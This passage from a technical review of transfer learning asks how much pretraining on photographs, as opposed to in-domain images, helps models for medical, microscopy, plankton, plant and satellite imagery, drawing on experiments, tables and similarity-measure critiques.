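The lowest layer accounts for less of the gain in accuracy. With 5,000 images, copying only that layer raised ResNet-50's AUROC from 92.2% to 92.9%, or 0.7 of the 2.4 points gained by copying all the weights. The other 1.7 points must have come from the layers above, through either their features or the scale of their weights.

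The second experiment isolated scale. For each layer l, Raghu and colleagues computed the mean μ_l and variance σ_l² of the pretrained weights, then drew every new weight independently from a normal distribution with those values:

w ~ N(μ_l, σ_l²)

The new weights have the same average and spread as the pretrained ones, but their arrangement is random. An edge detector works because its positive weights lie on one side and its negative weights on the other, so drawing each weight independently destroys it. The scale of the weights can still matter, because if they are too large or too small, signals grow or fade as they pass through dozens of layers, and training becomes slow.

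Networks initialized with these weight statistics learned much faster than networks with ordinary random weights. With 10,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 scored 93.3% with random weights, 94.4% with the statistics and 94.8% with the full pretrained weights. So 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained required no features from photographs. With 50,000 images, the statistics accounted for 0.2 of the 0.4 points gained. These differences are small and are reported without error bars, so the exact shares are uncertain.

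*Transfusion* therefore supports the claim that useful features sit mainly in the lowest layers. It also supports a separate, stronger claim that part of what people call transfer isn't a transfer of features at all.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found more evidence for the second claim. They cut the new task's images into square blocks, shuffled the blocks, and trained both pretrained and randomly initialised networks on the shuffled images. Smaller blocks leave fewer recognisable parts, and when each block is one pixel, only the pixel values remain. On photographs and clip art, the relative benefit of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if networks reuse visual features. On quick line drawings the benefit did not shrink, and pretrained networks still learned quickly even when individual pixels were shuffled.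 Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that feature reuse is very important, especially when the new images resemble photographs, but that it isn't the only source of the benefit.

### When the features matter

Raghu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, mostly on very large datasets. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues, 2022) widened the test to five datasets and four architectures. Two were convolutional (ResNet-50 and Inception-v3) and two were *vision transformers* (DeiT-S and Swin-T), the family that includes DINOv3.

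These architectures differ in how many assumptions about images are built into their design. Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. DeiT has almost no such assumptions built in and must learn them from data. Swin restores some of them.

Matsoukas and colleagues trained each network from random weights, from weight statistics and from full ImageNet weights, five times each. Their scores make it possible to work out how much of the gain requires the features themselves:

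share = (full − statistics) / (full − random)

One example is DeiT-S on APTOS2019, a set of 3,662 retinal photographs graded by severity. Results are scored by *quadratic kappa*, which measures agreement with the human grades beyond chance and penalises large errors more than small ones. DeiT-S scored 0.684 starting from random weights, 0.721 starting from only the statistics of the pretrained weights, and 0.894 starting from the full pretrained weights. The full weights therefore gained 0.210 over random weights, and 0.173 of that gain, or about 82%, needed the actual features.

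ResNet-50 gives the opposite result on PatchCamelyon, a set of 327,680 patches from lymph-node slides. It scored 0.948, 0.959 and 0.960, so the features account for 0.001 of the 0.012 gain, or about 8%. Repeated runs varied by 0.003 to 0.008, so the features' contribution was indistinguishable from zero.

The table gives the mean scores for these two networks on all five datasets, with the shares calculated the same way. The score is recall for skin lesions and AUROC for the last three datasets.

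| Dataset | Images | Network | Random | Statistics | Full weights | Share from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019, retinas | 3,662 | DeiT-S | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 82% |
| | | ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 93% |
| ISIC 2019, skin lesions | 25,331 | DeiT-S | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 | 88% |
| | | ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | 122% |
| DDSM, mammograms | 10,239 | DeiT-S | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 | 129% |
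| | | ResNet-50 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 63% |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 224,316 | DeiT-S | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 | 112% |
| | | ResNet-50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 150% |
| PatchCamelyon, lymph nodes | 327,680 | DeiT-S | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 | 112% |
| | | ResNet-50 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 8% |

A share above 100% means that the statistics alone did worse than ordinary random weights, so the features also made up that loss. The ratio is also unstable when the gain is tiny, as with ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, where the 150% is a share of a gain of only 0.004.

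Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps more when the medical dataset is small, when its images are more similar to ImageNet's and when the architecture has fewer built-in assumptions. They regard what Raghu and colleagues found as an isolated case, in which a convolutional network is trained on a large dataset very different from ImageNet.

There is strong evidence that the benefit of pretraining depends on dataset size, because Raghu and colleagues compared different amounts of training data from a single retinal collection, so the kind of image stayed the same. Pretraining improved ResNet-50 by 2.4 points when it was trained on 5,000 retinal images, 0.4 points with 50,000 and 0.1 with 100,000.

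The effect of distance from ImageNet is harder to establish. Matsoukas and colleagues measured distance with the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, which compares the average and spread of a photo-trained network's features for two collections of images. By this measure, skin lesions were closest to ImageNet (141) and lymph nodes were farthest (202), followed by chest X-rays (181). But the lymph-node and X-ray datasets are by far the largest, so size could account for their small gains. The measure also depends on features learned from photographs, even when it is applied to tissue, and Matsoukas and colleagues acknowledge that it may be imperfect.

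A large contribution from features can also reflect a weakness of the architecture. On chest X-rays, DeiT-S gained 0.052 from pretraining and ended at 0.792, slightly below a ResNet-50 trained from random weights. DeiT-S had learned things from photographs that are built into convolution, such as attention to nearby pixels. Matsoukas and colleagues also did not test the small convolutional networks that Raghu and colleagues found to need little pretraining, so their reply does not refute that finding.

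### Lowest layers and low-level features

Both claims in *Transfusion* locate feature reuse in the network's lowest layers. To test this, Matsoukas and colleagues copied the pretrained weights up to a chosen block and filled the remaining blocks with random values that matched the pretrained weights' statistics. On small datasets, each additional copied block improved ResNet-50 slightly, so reuse extended well above the edge detectors. On large datasets, its scores stayed roughly the same however many blocks they copied.

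DeiT-S improved sharply over its first few blocks and then levelled off. A version with only five of its twelve blocks did about as well as the whole network. This supports the low-level view only if the early blocks compute low-level features, and in a transformer they may not. Each patch can draw on every other patch from the first block onward, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant parts of an image.

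Matsoukas and colleagues tested what the early blocks contain by running a nearest-neighbour search, with 200 neighbours, on the features at each depth after fine-tuning. If a layer records only edges and simple textures, images with the same diagnosis should not cluster together there. In DeiT-S, the search's accuracy rose steeply within the early blocks and levelled off about halfway up. The researchers conclude that the reused early blocks create high-level features. Networks that started from only the statistics of the pretrained weights lacked the right mixture of nearby and distant connections. Their attention was spread over the whole image at every depth, and the medical datasets were too small to correct this.

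These experiments let the weights change during training, so they show what makes a good starting point. When Raghu and colleagues instead froze the lower layers and trained only those above, layers pretrained on ImageNet did much better than random ones on retinal images. On chest X-rays, the pretrained layers also did better for most diseases, but by a much smaller margin.

In *Are Natural Domain Foundation Models Useful for Medical Image Classification?*, Palés Huix, Ganeshan and colleagues (2023) examined the same question with five newer backbones, including DINOv2. They froze each backbone from the bottom up, one block at a time, and fine-tuned the remaining blocks on mammograms, chest X-rays, and images of retinas and skin lesions. For almost every backbone, freezing up to the eighth block reduced performance only slightly, while freezing beyond it reduced performance much more. They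 attribute the larger drop to late features being too specialised for the original training task.

Another of their results suggests a less drastic reading. They froze DINOv2 and compared a linear classifier on top of it with a much larger one, a complete DeiT-B network.

| Dataset | Measure | Frozen, linear classifier | Frozen, DeiT-B on top | Fine-tuned, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
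| Retinas | Kappa | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Mammograms | AUROC | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.966 |
| Skin lesions | Recall | 0.569 | 0.790 | 0.859 |
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.722 | 0.798 | 0.812 |

On skin lesions, the larger classifier, DeiT-B, closed about three quarters of the gap between frozen and fine-tuned features. DINOv2's frozen output therefore still contained much of the relevant information, which the linear classifier didn't use. The comparison isn't quite even, because the linear classifier received only the vector that summarises the image, while DeiT-B received a vector for every patch. Still, a poor linear probe result doesn't prove that only edges and textures carried over.

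The skin-lesion dataset was the closest to ImageNet of the five that Matsoukas and colleagues compared, yet freezing the late blocks reduced performance on it the most. A close resemblance to photographs may help fine-tuning without making the late features usable without further training, particularly when the task is distinguishing nine kinds of lesion.

### What similarity scores can and cannot show

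Researchers also look for reuse by comparing a network's features before and after fine-tuning. They run the same n images through both versions and put the features from one layer in two tables, X and Y, with one row per image and one column per feature. They then subtract each column's mean.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Reversible linear mixing of the features doesn't change the result, which is convenient because a network could undo such mixing in its next layer. However, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that measures with this property can't distinguish related features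 from unrelated ones when there are at least as many features as images.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) instead. Its simplest form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. An equivalent description is easier to picture. For each network, take every pair of images and compute the dot product of their two feature vectors, which gives an n-by-n table of how alike the images are to that network. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 when they match up to overall scale, and it doesn't change if one rotates the feature space.

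These measures can show where fine-tuning changed the features. Neyshabur and colleagues compared an ImageNet ResNet-50 with the same network after fine-tuning on chest X-rays. CKA fell from 0.62 at the first layer through 0.46, 0.29 and 0.19 to 0.05 at the last block. Palés Huix and colleagues also found that the early layers of newer backbones changed little and the late layers changed a lot. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for outlining organs and tumours on CT.

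A feature that stays the same during training may still be useless. Raghu and colleagues found that ResNet-50's lowest layers hardly changed during training even when they started from random weights. A large network has so many weights that it can fit the task while leaving some of them almost untouched. Similarity before and after training is therefore evidence of reuse only where it is clearly higher for pretrained weights than for random ones. In ResNet-50 that was true only of the lowest two stages. One of the small networks, by contrast, erased some of its pretrained Gabor filters during training on retinal images, and developed none when it started from random weights.

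A large change also doesn't mean that pretraining failed to help, since features can be a good starting point and still need to change. Recent studies disagree about how the amount of change relates to performance. *Learning Features, Not Layouts* (2026) compared two designs pretrained on ImageNet and found that the one with higher CKA in its early and middle layers gained more on the BUSI dataset from pretraining. The paper calls this a correlate of the gain, "not direct proof of feature reuse". In *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026), the best-performing networks were those whose deep layers had changed most.

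The size of a CKA score is also hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that even unrelated features score above zero. If both networks produce d independent features of equal variance for n images, and d is much smaller than n, the expected score for unrelated features is about d/n, or 0.1 with 1,000 features and 10,000 images. Wider networks can therefore score higher even when their features are no more alike. Searching many pairs of layers and reporting the best match inflates the score again. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the images in one network's feature table, so that its rows no longer match the other's, and count only the similarity that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores.

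CKA can also understate similarity. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a case in which researchers moved a single image's vector in one of two identical sets of features. CKA dropped almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate.

Two of the main studies got opposite results with CKA. Neyshabur and colleagues compared a pretrained ResNet-50 with one that started from random weights, after training both on chest X-rays. Similarity was below 0.01 everywhere except the last block, where it was 0.08. Matsoukas and colleagues found that, except in the final layers, ResNet-50 learned similar features whether it started from pretrained weights or only from the statistics of those weights. The different starting weights or details of the calculation may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, tests that replace or freeze weights and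 then measure performance are better evidence about reuse than similarity scores.

### Shape, texture and colour

"Low-level structure" covers several visual cues, and the ones that are useful in photographs may not be the ones that are useful in scientific images. According to a well-known line of research, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. When tested on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, the networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture. If they do rely mainly on texture, they might transfer well to images of tissue and land cover, where texture is often informative.

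Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this test was lopsided because the texture covered the whole picture, including the background. They instead measured how far accuracy fell when they suppressed one cue at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by turning the image grey.

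On photographs, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture and 92% without colour. It kept only 28% when each photograph was cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces were shuffled, while people who saw the same shuffled pictures for a fifth of a second kept 76%. The network therefore depended most on *local shape*, meaning the contours of an object's parts. More recent training methods reduced this dependence, raising the same architecture's figure on shuffled photographs to 62%.

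Burgert and colleagues next trained ResNet-50 on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial or satellite images. To compare tasks with different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means the accuracy on unaltered images:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

On average within each field, networks for photographs depended most on shape. Those for medical images stood out for their dependence on colour, and those for satellite images for their dependence on texture. Results varied widely among the medical datasets. Weakening texture moderately reduced performance on images of tissue and blood cells but had little effect on those of retinas or skin lesions, and chest X-rays have no colour to remove. The retinal result deserves little weight because that network classified only 57.5% of the unaltered images correctly.

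The tissue result fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that diagnosis from slides depends more on fine texture than diagnosis from X-rays or CT scans does. But Burgert and colleagues trained the medical and satellite networks in this comparison from random weights, so the results show which cues help with each task, not what a photo-trained backbone can represent.

In a further experiment, networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights showed the same overall patterns, but the satellite networks became more like networks trained on photographs. Shuffling the pieces hurt some of them by up to 7% more, and removing texture or colour hurt some by up to 20% less. On tissue, by contrast, pretraining made the network more sensitive to the loss of texture. Pretraining on photographs therefore affected which cues the fine-tuned networks used, and the direction of the change depended on the task.

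All these tests are approximate, since no filter removes texture and leaves everything else intact. Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure this effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges of an eight-by-eight shuffle over unshuffled photographs. The lines alone cut the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, and actual shuffling cut it to 7%. Disrupted shape accounts for much of the drop, but a substantial part comes from the added edges.

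## The case for pretraining on scientific images

Specialists often rely on details that rarely appear in everyday photographs. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan, 2026) describes plankton species that differ only in a small spine or flagellum (a whip-like tail), or in faint banding inside the cell. On the third view, each scientific field should pretrain on its own images, because training on everyday photographs, however many, does not reward a backbone for learning such distinctions.

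Supporters of the general view can reply that a spine is also a thin line against a plain background, so thin-line features learned from photographs may already capture it.

A fair test of pretraining on scientific images compares two backbones that differ only in their pretraining images, with the same architecture, number of pretraining images and training method. Published comparisons rarely match all three. In Liu and colleagues' test on lymph-node slides, for example, the tissue-trained UNI clearly beat DINOv3-S, but the two backbones also differ in size and training method.

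### Cells under the microscope

Drug researchers often use a procedure called Cell Painting. They treat cells with a compound or switch off a gene, stain the cells with six fluorescent dyes, and record five image channels that show eight parts of the cell. If two compounds change the cells in the same way, they may work by the same mechanism.

*MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026) compared several ways of turning these images into numbers. CellProfiler, the oldest, involves no pretraining. It finds each cell and measures properties experts chose in advance, such as size, shape, texture and brightness. Two backbones, DINOv2 and a ResNet101 pretrained on ImageNet, had learned from photographs. Three others had learned from microscope images: OpenPhenom from Cell Painting, SubCell from other fluorescence images, and CLOOME from Cell Painting images paired with the chemical structures of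 the compounds. An untrained ResNet101 was a baseline.

Hayir and colleagues kept every network frozen and reduced each method's output to the 64 directions in which it varied most. For each compound, they then ranked the others by the similarity of their features and took the top 1%. Suppose that a of the selected compounds share the mechanism and b do not, while among the rest c share it and d do not. The *odds ratio* is

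OR = ad / (bc)

and a value above 1 means that the selection contains more matches than chance would give. A second task did the same for genes that work together. A third tested whether a single sample's nearest neighbour had received the same treatment.

The photo-trained backbones did best at grouping compounds by mechanism. CellProfiler and CLOOME did best on genes, but CLOOME lost its advantage when the search excluded images from the same experimental batch. CellProfiler was best at matching single samples in most settings. DINOv2 beat all three microscopy backbones in most settings, and no learned model beat CellProfiler in every setting.

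These results are stronger evidence against today's microscopy backbones than against microscopy pretraining in general, because architecture, data size and training method all varied. Hayir and colleagues suggest that photographs may give a backbone a greater variety of generic features, which microscopy models seem to lose. The rankings also mean little across laboratories. When the search for shared mechanisms excluded images from the same institution, every method found significant matches for fewer than 5% of compounds, about the rate expected by chance.

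Two details still favour the specialists' argument. The photo-trained networks mostly found matches for the same compounds, and other methods found matches for compounds that these networks missed. CellProfiler also measures cell size directly, whereas random resizing during pretraining trains a network to ignore size. Networks pretrained on photographs may therefore miss some distinctions that matter, but networks pretrained on cells have not reliably learned them either. Part of CellProfiler's success comes from the processing after feature extraction, which helped it more than the other methods because so many of its measurements overlap.

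### Plankton and plants

The plankton evidence comes closer to a matched test. Kareinen, Eerola and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Fine-Grained Plankton Recognition*, used a *masked autoencoder*, a network that learns by filling in the hidden parts of an image. They divided each image into 196 patches and hid 75% of them. An encoder processed the visible patches, and a small decoder predicted the pixels of the hidden ones. Training minimised

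L = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the N hidden patches, xᵢ is the original patch and x̂ᵢ the prediction. Afterwards they discarded the decoder and fine-tuned the encoder to recognise species.

Kareinen and colleagues compared three encoders of the same architecture, two pretrained on plankton images and one on ImageNet. One plankton encoder learned from 443,000 images, which included the later test images without their labels. The other learned from 280,000 images that excluded the test collection and the classes it shared with a related collection. They describe all three pretraining strategies as self-supervised, so the main imbalance was in the number of images, which favoured ImageNet because it is three to four times larger than their plankton collections.

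With all the labels, every encoder scored between 98.2% and 99.3% on laboratory-grown plankton photographed with three instruments, so the choice of pretraining hardly mattered. With 1% of the labels, both plankton encoders clearly beat the ImageNet encoder. The plankton encoder that had already processed the test images reached 97% on one instrument with six to nine labelled images per species. The ImageNet encoder recognised some species well but confused similar species.

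The encoder pretrained on photographs could therefore learn these distinctions from about 11,000 labelled images. With plankton pretraining, about a hundred were enough, which is a large benefit for a laboratory that must pay an expert to label each image. But Kareinen and colleagues changed the encoders' weights in every test, so they did not measure which distinctions the frozen features already contained.

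Guo, Majumder and colleagues (2026) did use frozen features, in a test on plants. In *Scalable In-Domain Self-Supervised Foundation Model for Dense Representation Transfer*, they argue that features learned on everyday photographs are often enough for recognising a plant but not for outlining it pixel by pixel. They pretrained a masked autoencoder on more than 10 million overlapping tiles cut from about 160,000 plant images. Its average Dice score for outlining plants was 0.869, against 0.799 for one pretrained on ImageNet. With a tenth of the annotations, the scores were 0.749 and 0.599, so the advantage again grew when there were fewer labels.

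Both backbones were transformers trained to fill in hidden patches, but this time the in-domain backbone had far more training images. Some of the test plants had appeared, unlabelled, in its pretraining data. Only 55 images had hand-drawn outlines, and a fifth of those were used for testing, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

Pretraining on images from the target field can help even when those images are photographs. *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations* (2026) found that switching from generic photographs to plant photographs helped more in telling plant species apart than using a larger model did. Plants are common in everyday photographs, so the advantage can't come only from the subject being unfamiliar.

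The training method can matter as much as the images. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues trained a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise, on plankton alone. They mixed each image x with random noise ε,

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives, and the network learned to predict ε. A linear probe on its frozen features classified 92.4% of images correctly on a set of 70 plankton classes. Two photo-trained backbones, a masked autoencoder and DINOv3, reached 84.7% and 80.3%.

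All three models had learned from plankton, because the two photo-trained backbones had received further self-supervised training on the same plankton images as the diffusion model. The comparison is therefore better evidence about training methods than about the benefit of in-domain pretraining. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues note that reconstructing an image preserves fine detail, whereas matching altered views of it, as DINOv3 does, encourages a network to ignore some differences. The order of the three scores fits that explanation. The diffusion model also had an advantage because the researchers used labelled images to choose the best of 108 combinations of layer and noise level.

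### A biological backbone meets plankton

If subject matter defines a domain, a backbone pretrained on living things should be a good starting point for plankton images. BioCLIP and its successor BioCLIP 2 learned to match images of organisms with their taxonomic names. In *zero-shot* classification, a user can classify a new image without labelled examples by choosing the name whose text vector is closest to the image's vector.

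In *Planktonzilla*, Contreras, Valenzuela and colleagues (2026) assembled 17.4 million images from thirteen imaging systems. Of these, 3.74 million show plankton, and the rest show mostly debris and imaging artefacts. They used part of the plankton set to train four models further with the same image-and-name method. Two started from BioCLIP or BioCLIP 2, and two from backbones trained on general web images and their captions. They tested the models on 220 plankton classes absent from this training, drawn from four collections they had set aside.

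The table gives macro F1 for identifying species. "Five examples" means that the classifier received five labelled images per class.

| Size | Starting backbone | Further plankton training | Zero-shot | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | BioCLIP | No | 0.010 | 0.180 |
| Smaller | BioCLIP | Yes | 0.023 | 0.172 |
| Smaller | OpenAI, web images | Yes | 0.055 | 0.213 |
| Larger | BioCLIP 2 | No | 0.015 | 0.202 |
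| Larger | BioCLIP 2 | Yes | 0.070 | 0.226 |
| Larger | LAION-2B, web images | Yes | 0.068 | 0.214 |

Within each backbone size, the architecture and the plankton training were the same, but the amount of pretraining data differed. Pretraining on general web images worked better than pretraining on photographs of birds, flowers and insects for the smaller backbone, and about as well for the larger one. Such nature photographs apparently help little with grey silhouettes from a flow-through microscope.

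Plankton training also helped much less with new classes than with familiar ones. On classes that appeared in training, the four models scored between 0.73 and 0.83 for species. On unseen classes with five examples, plankton training raised BioCLIP 2's score from 0.202 to 0.226 and slightly lowered BioCLIP's. Contreras and colleagues did not test the two general backbones before plankton training, so the table doesn't show how much the training helped them. The scores suggest that much of what a model learns from labelled plankton is specific to the classes in its training data.

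### Searching satellite archives

In *Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval*, Park, Seo and Choi (2026) tested backbones on image retrieval. Given one satellite image, a good backbone should retrieve others with the same label, without a classifier. They used the same datasets, search procedure and F1 measure for every backbone.

They tested the satellite-specific models both after training on images from the collection being searched and after training only on other satellite collections. The table gives the best satellite-specific score for each test, alongside the scores of two versions of DINOv3.

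| Collection | Satellite models, same collection | Satellite models, other collections | Photo-trained DINOv3 | Satellite-trained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEN-14K, radar | 76.4 | 58.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| BEN-14K, optical | 78.7 | 60.4 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| FMoW-RGB | 73.5 | 57.8 | 78.6 | 50.3 |
| FMoW-Sentinel | 75.9 | 59.7 | 71.4 | 66.8 |

Satellite models had the best score on three of the four tests when they had trained on the same collection as the test images. When they had not, DINOv3 and an ordinary masked autoencoder, both pretrained on photographs, beat all of them on every test. The satellite models' advantage therefore came from training on that collection and did not extend to satellite images in general.

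In what they call a controlled comparison, Park and colleagues controlled the tests more than the backbones, which differed in architecture and training method. To equalise the pretraining data, they report using versions of the general models pretrained on ImageNet. But Meta pretrained DINOv3 on a far larger set of web images, so it is unclear how equal the data were.

The two versions of DINOv3, one trained on photographs and the other on satellite images, are the closest to a matched pair. They scored within one point of each other on both BEN-14K tests, but the photo-trained version led by 28 points on FMoW-RGB, whose labels record what people use a site for. Its largest lead in Meta's own satellite tests was under seven points, so something specific to the FMoW-RGB test may explain part of the 28-point gap.

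Training on many in-domain images also doesn't guarantee success. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (Iqbal, Wongso and Salim, 2026) predicted commuting between districts of US counties from satellite images and population figures. Features from satellite-trained DINOv3 scored 0.511 for overlap between predicted and actual flows, where 1 is perfect. Features from RemoteCLIP, which was trained on a much smaller set of captioned satellite images, scored 0.602. Captions often mention what a place is for, which may matter more for predicting commuting than precise outlines do. The training methods again differed, so the result can't isolate the effect of captions.

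### Satellite pretraining for retinal scans

Budimir, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models*, asked whether pretraining on images from a field other than the one being studied might beat pretraining on photographs. They used the satellite-trained and photo-trained versions of DINOv3 to analyse scans of the eye. Neither version had been trained specifically on medical images.

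Both backbones had the same architecture, with about 300 million weights, and were trained by nearly the same method. The satellite version was trained on 493 million images, less than a third as many as the photo-trained version, so a larger training set can't explain any advantage it has. Budimir and colleagues froze both backbones and trained only a linear layer to outline structures.

Most of the scans were *en face*, showing the retina from the front. The set also included *optical coherence tomography* (OCT) scans, which show the retina's layers in cross-section. The table gives Dice scores in per cent for some of the tasks.

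| Scan | Structure | Satellite images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-widefield, en face | Haemorrhages | 42.5 | 37.3 |
| Ultra-widefield, en face | Vessels | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| Adaptive optics, en face | Capillaries | 60.2 | 56.1 |
| Colour photograph, en face | Four lesion types and optic disc | 48.0 | 45.7 |
| Colour photograph, en face | Vessels | 60.5 | 60.6 |
| OCT, cross-section | Nerve fibre layer | 87.6 | 85.3 |
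| OCT, cross-section | Ganglion cell and inner plexiform layers | 88.8 | 85.7 |

The satellite version also did better on arteries, veins and large vessels in OCT angiography, which maps blood flow. It graded diabetic eye disease more accurately from colour and ultra-widefield images.

Satellite pretraining had no consistent advantage on several other tasks. The photo-trained version was better at outlining the *optic disc*, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and neither version was consistently better on the vessel-free zone at the centre of the retina. In OCT cross-sections, satellite pretraining was better for all eight layers, but photo pretraining was better for three of five kinds of lesion, with a lead of 3.4 points on pockets of fluid within the retina. Photo pretraining was also more accurate at grading diabetic swelling from OCT, at 86.2% against 83.9%, while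 a backbone pretrained on OCT scans reached 88.9%.

Budimir and colleagues attribute the satellite version's success to a resemblance between satellite and medical images. Rivers and roads are long, thin and sharply bounded, like blood vessels, and scattered trees and houses resemble small lesions. This is plausible, but their results only partly fit it. The benefit should be clearest for vessels in colour photographs, but the versions tied on that test, which had 200 images. The ultra-widefield vessel collection had only 15 images in total, and the capillary test had 14. The satellite version's lead was largest on haemorrhages, which are not tube-shaped.

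Other properties of satellite images could also be responsible, such as their fixed scale, the lack of a natural up or down, and the many small targets in each frame. Testing the explanation directly would require pretraining one backbone on scenes full of roads and rivers and another on an equal number of scenes without them.

Budimir and colleagues also tested DINOv3-RETFound, the photo-trained version further trained on 904,000 colour photographs of the retina. On the colour images it scored 42.4 for lesions and optic disc, and 54.6 for vessels. Both scores are below those of the photo-trained version, so in-domain pretraining had made the features worse for outlining. The researchers suspect the training recipe, which was aimed at classification and omitted the objective that keeps DINOv3's patch vectors precise.

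### Subject matter or visual structure

Chest X-rays and chest CT show the same organs but look very different, so comparing them helps separate two meanings of "domain". Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, pretrained the same small vision transformer separately on chest X-rays, chest CT slices and OCT scans of the retina, using 100,000 images and the same self-supervised method each time. Krones then fine-tuned every model on chest X-rays from one US hospital collection and tested it on data from that collection and elsewhere.

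The table gives AUROC, averaged over 14 conditions for the first test set and five for the others.

| Pretraining | NIH, USA | VinDr, Vietnam | PadChest, Spain | CheXpert, USA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| ImageNet | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.797 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.741 |
| Chest CT | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.868 | 0.718 |
| Retinal OCT | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.884 | 0.721 |

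Pretraining on X-rays beat pretraining on ImageNet on all four test sets. Pretraining on chest CT did worse than ImageNet on all four. It also did worse than pretraining on retinal scans, which don't show the chest at all, so shared anatomy evidently helped little. The CT result may partly reflect a lack of variety, because Krones counted each slice of a scan as a separate image and neighbouring slices are nearly alike. The ImageNet model also wasn't matched to the others, because it used existing weights.

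The training method mattered as well as the images. A network trained from random weights on the labels of the same chest X-ray collection scored only 0.723 on the NIH test and 0.655 on the Vietnamese one, both well below the scores from ImageNet pretraining.

Subject matter is therefore a poor guide to which pretraining will help. Choosing by subject would mean using chest CT for chest X-rays, BioCLIP for plankton and satellite-trained DINOv3 for satellite archives, but none of these consistently outperformed pretraining on general images. Visual structure, including scale and the amount of fine detail, accounts for more of the results. It explains why images from the same kind of instrument are usually the safest choice, and why satellite images can help with retinal images.

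Which visual structure matters also depends on the task. Satellite-trained features that outlined haemorrhages well were worse for grading swelling, so no single measure of distance between two kinds of image can predict every result. "Visual structure" is also loosely defined, since almost any success can be attributed to some resemblance afterwards. A stricter test would rank several image collections by their resemblance to the target before any training, then pretrain identical backbones on the same number of equally varied images from each. Krones's experiment comes close to this design, but it covered only three kinds of medical image and included no advance ranking.

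## How much of a good score comes from learned features

Comparing two pretrained backbones shows which one scores higher, but not how much of either score required pretraining. In Glocker and colleagues' test of predicting patients' recorded race, for example, a backbone with random weights achieved more than half of the photo-trained backbone's advantage over guessing. That portion must have come from the images and the network's architecture.

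A score should be compared with a *floor*, the score a method can reach without the ability being tested. Guessing is the usual floor, but it is often too low to be informative. In one of Hayir and colleagues' Cell Painting tests, a method had to match a sample to another treated with the same compound, out of 301 compounds. Guessing succeeds 0.33% of the time, and even the weakest methods did about ten times better. One of the methods was an untrained ResNet101, so beating chance on this test is weak evidence of learning. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) draws the same lesson from time series data and recommends comparing pretrained weights with random weights in the same architecture.

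Untrained networks can do well because random filters still measure something. Suppose a filter with random weights k₁, k₂, … slides over an image. At position p its response is

r(p) = k₁x₁(p) + k₂x₂(p) + …

where x₁(p), x₂(p), … are the pixels around p. Averaged over the whole image, r is roughly the average brightness multiplied by the sum of the weights. But most networks first replace negative responses with zero, and then the average also depends on how much r varies, which reflects contrast and graininess. Hundreds of such filters can distinguish a crowded dish of cells from a sparse one, although the network has never learned what a cell is. This control differs from starting a network with the statistics of pretrained weights, because here the random weights stay frozen.

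### Baselines that cannot know any biology

Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, tested how well such simple methods perform on standard microscopy benchmarks, using three kinds of baseline.

*Pixel statistics* are the mean, standard deviation and skewness (lopsidedness) of the brightness in each channel. They reduce a six-channel image to 18 numbers, which contain no information about where anything is.

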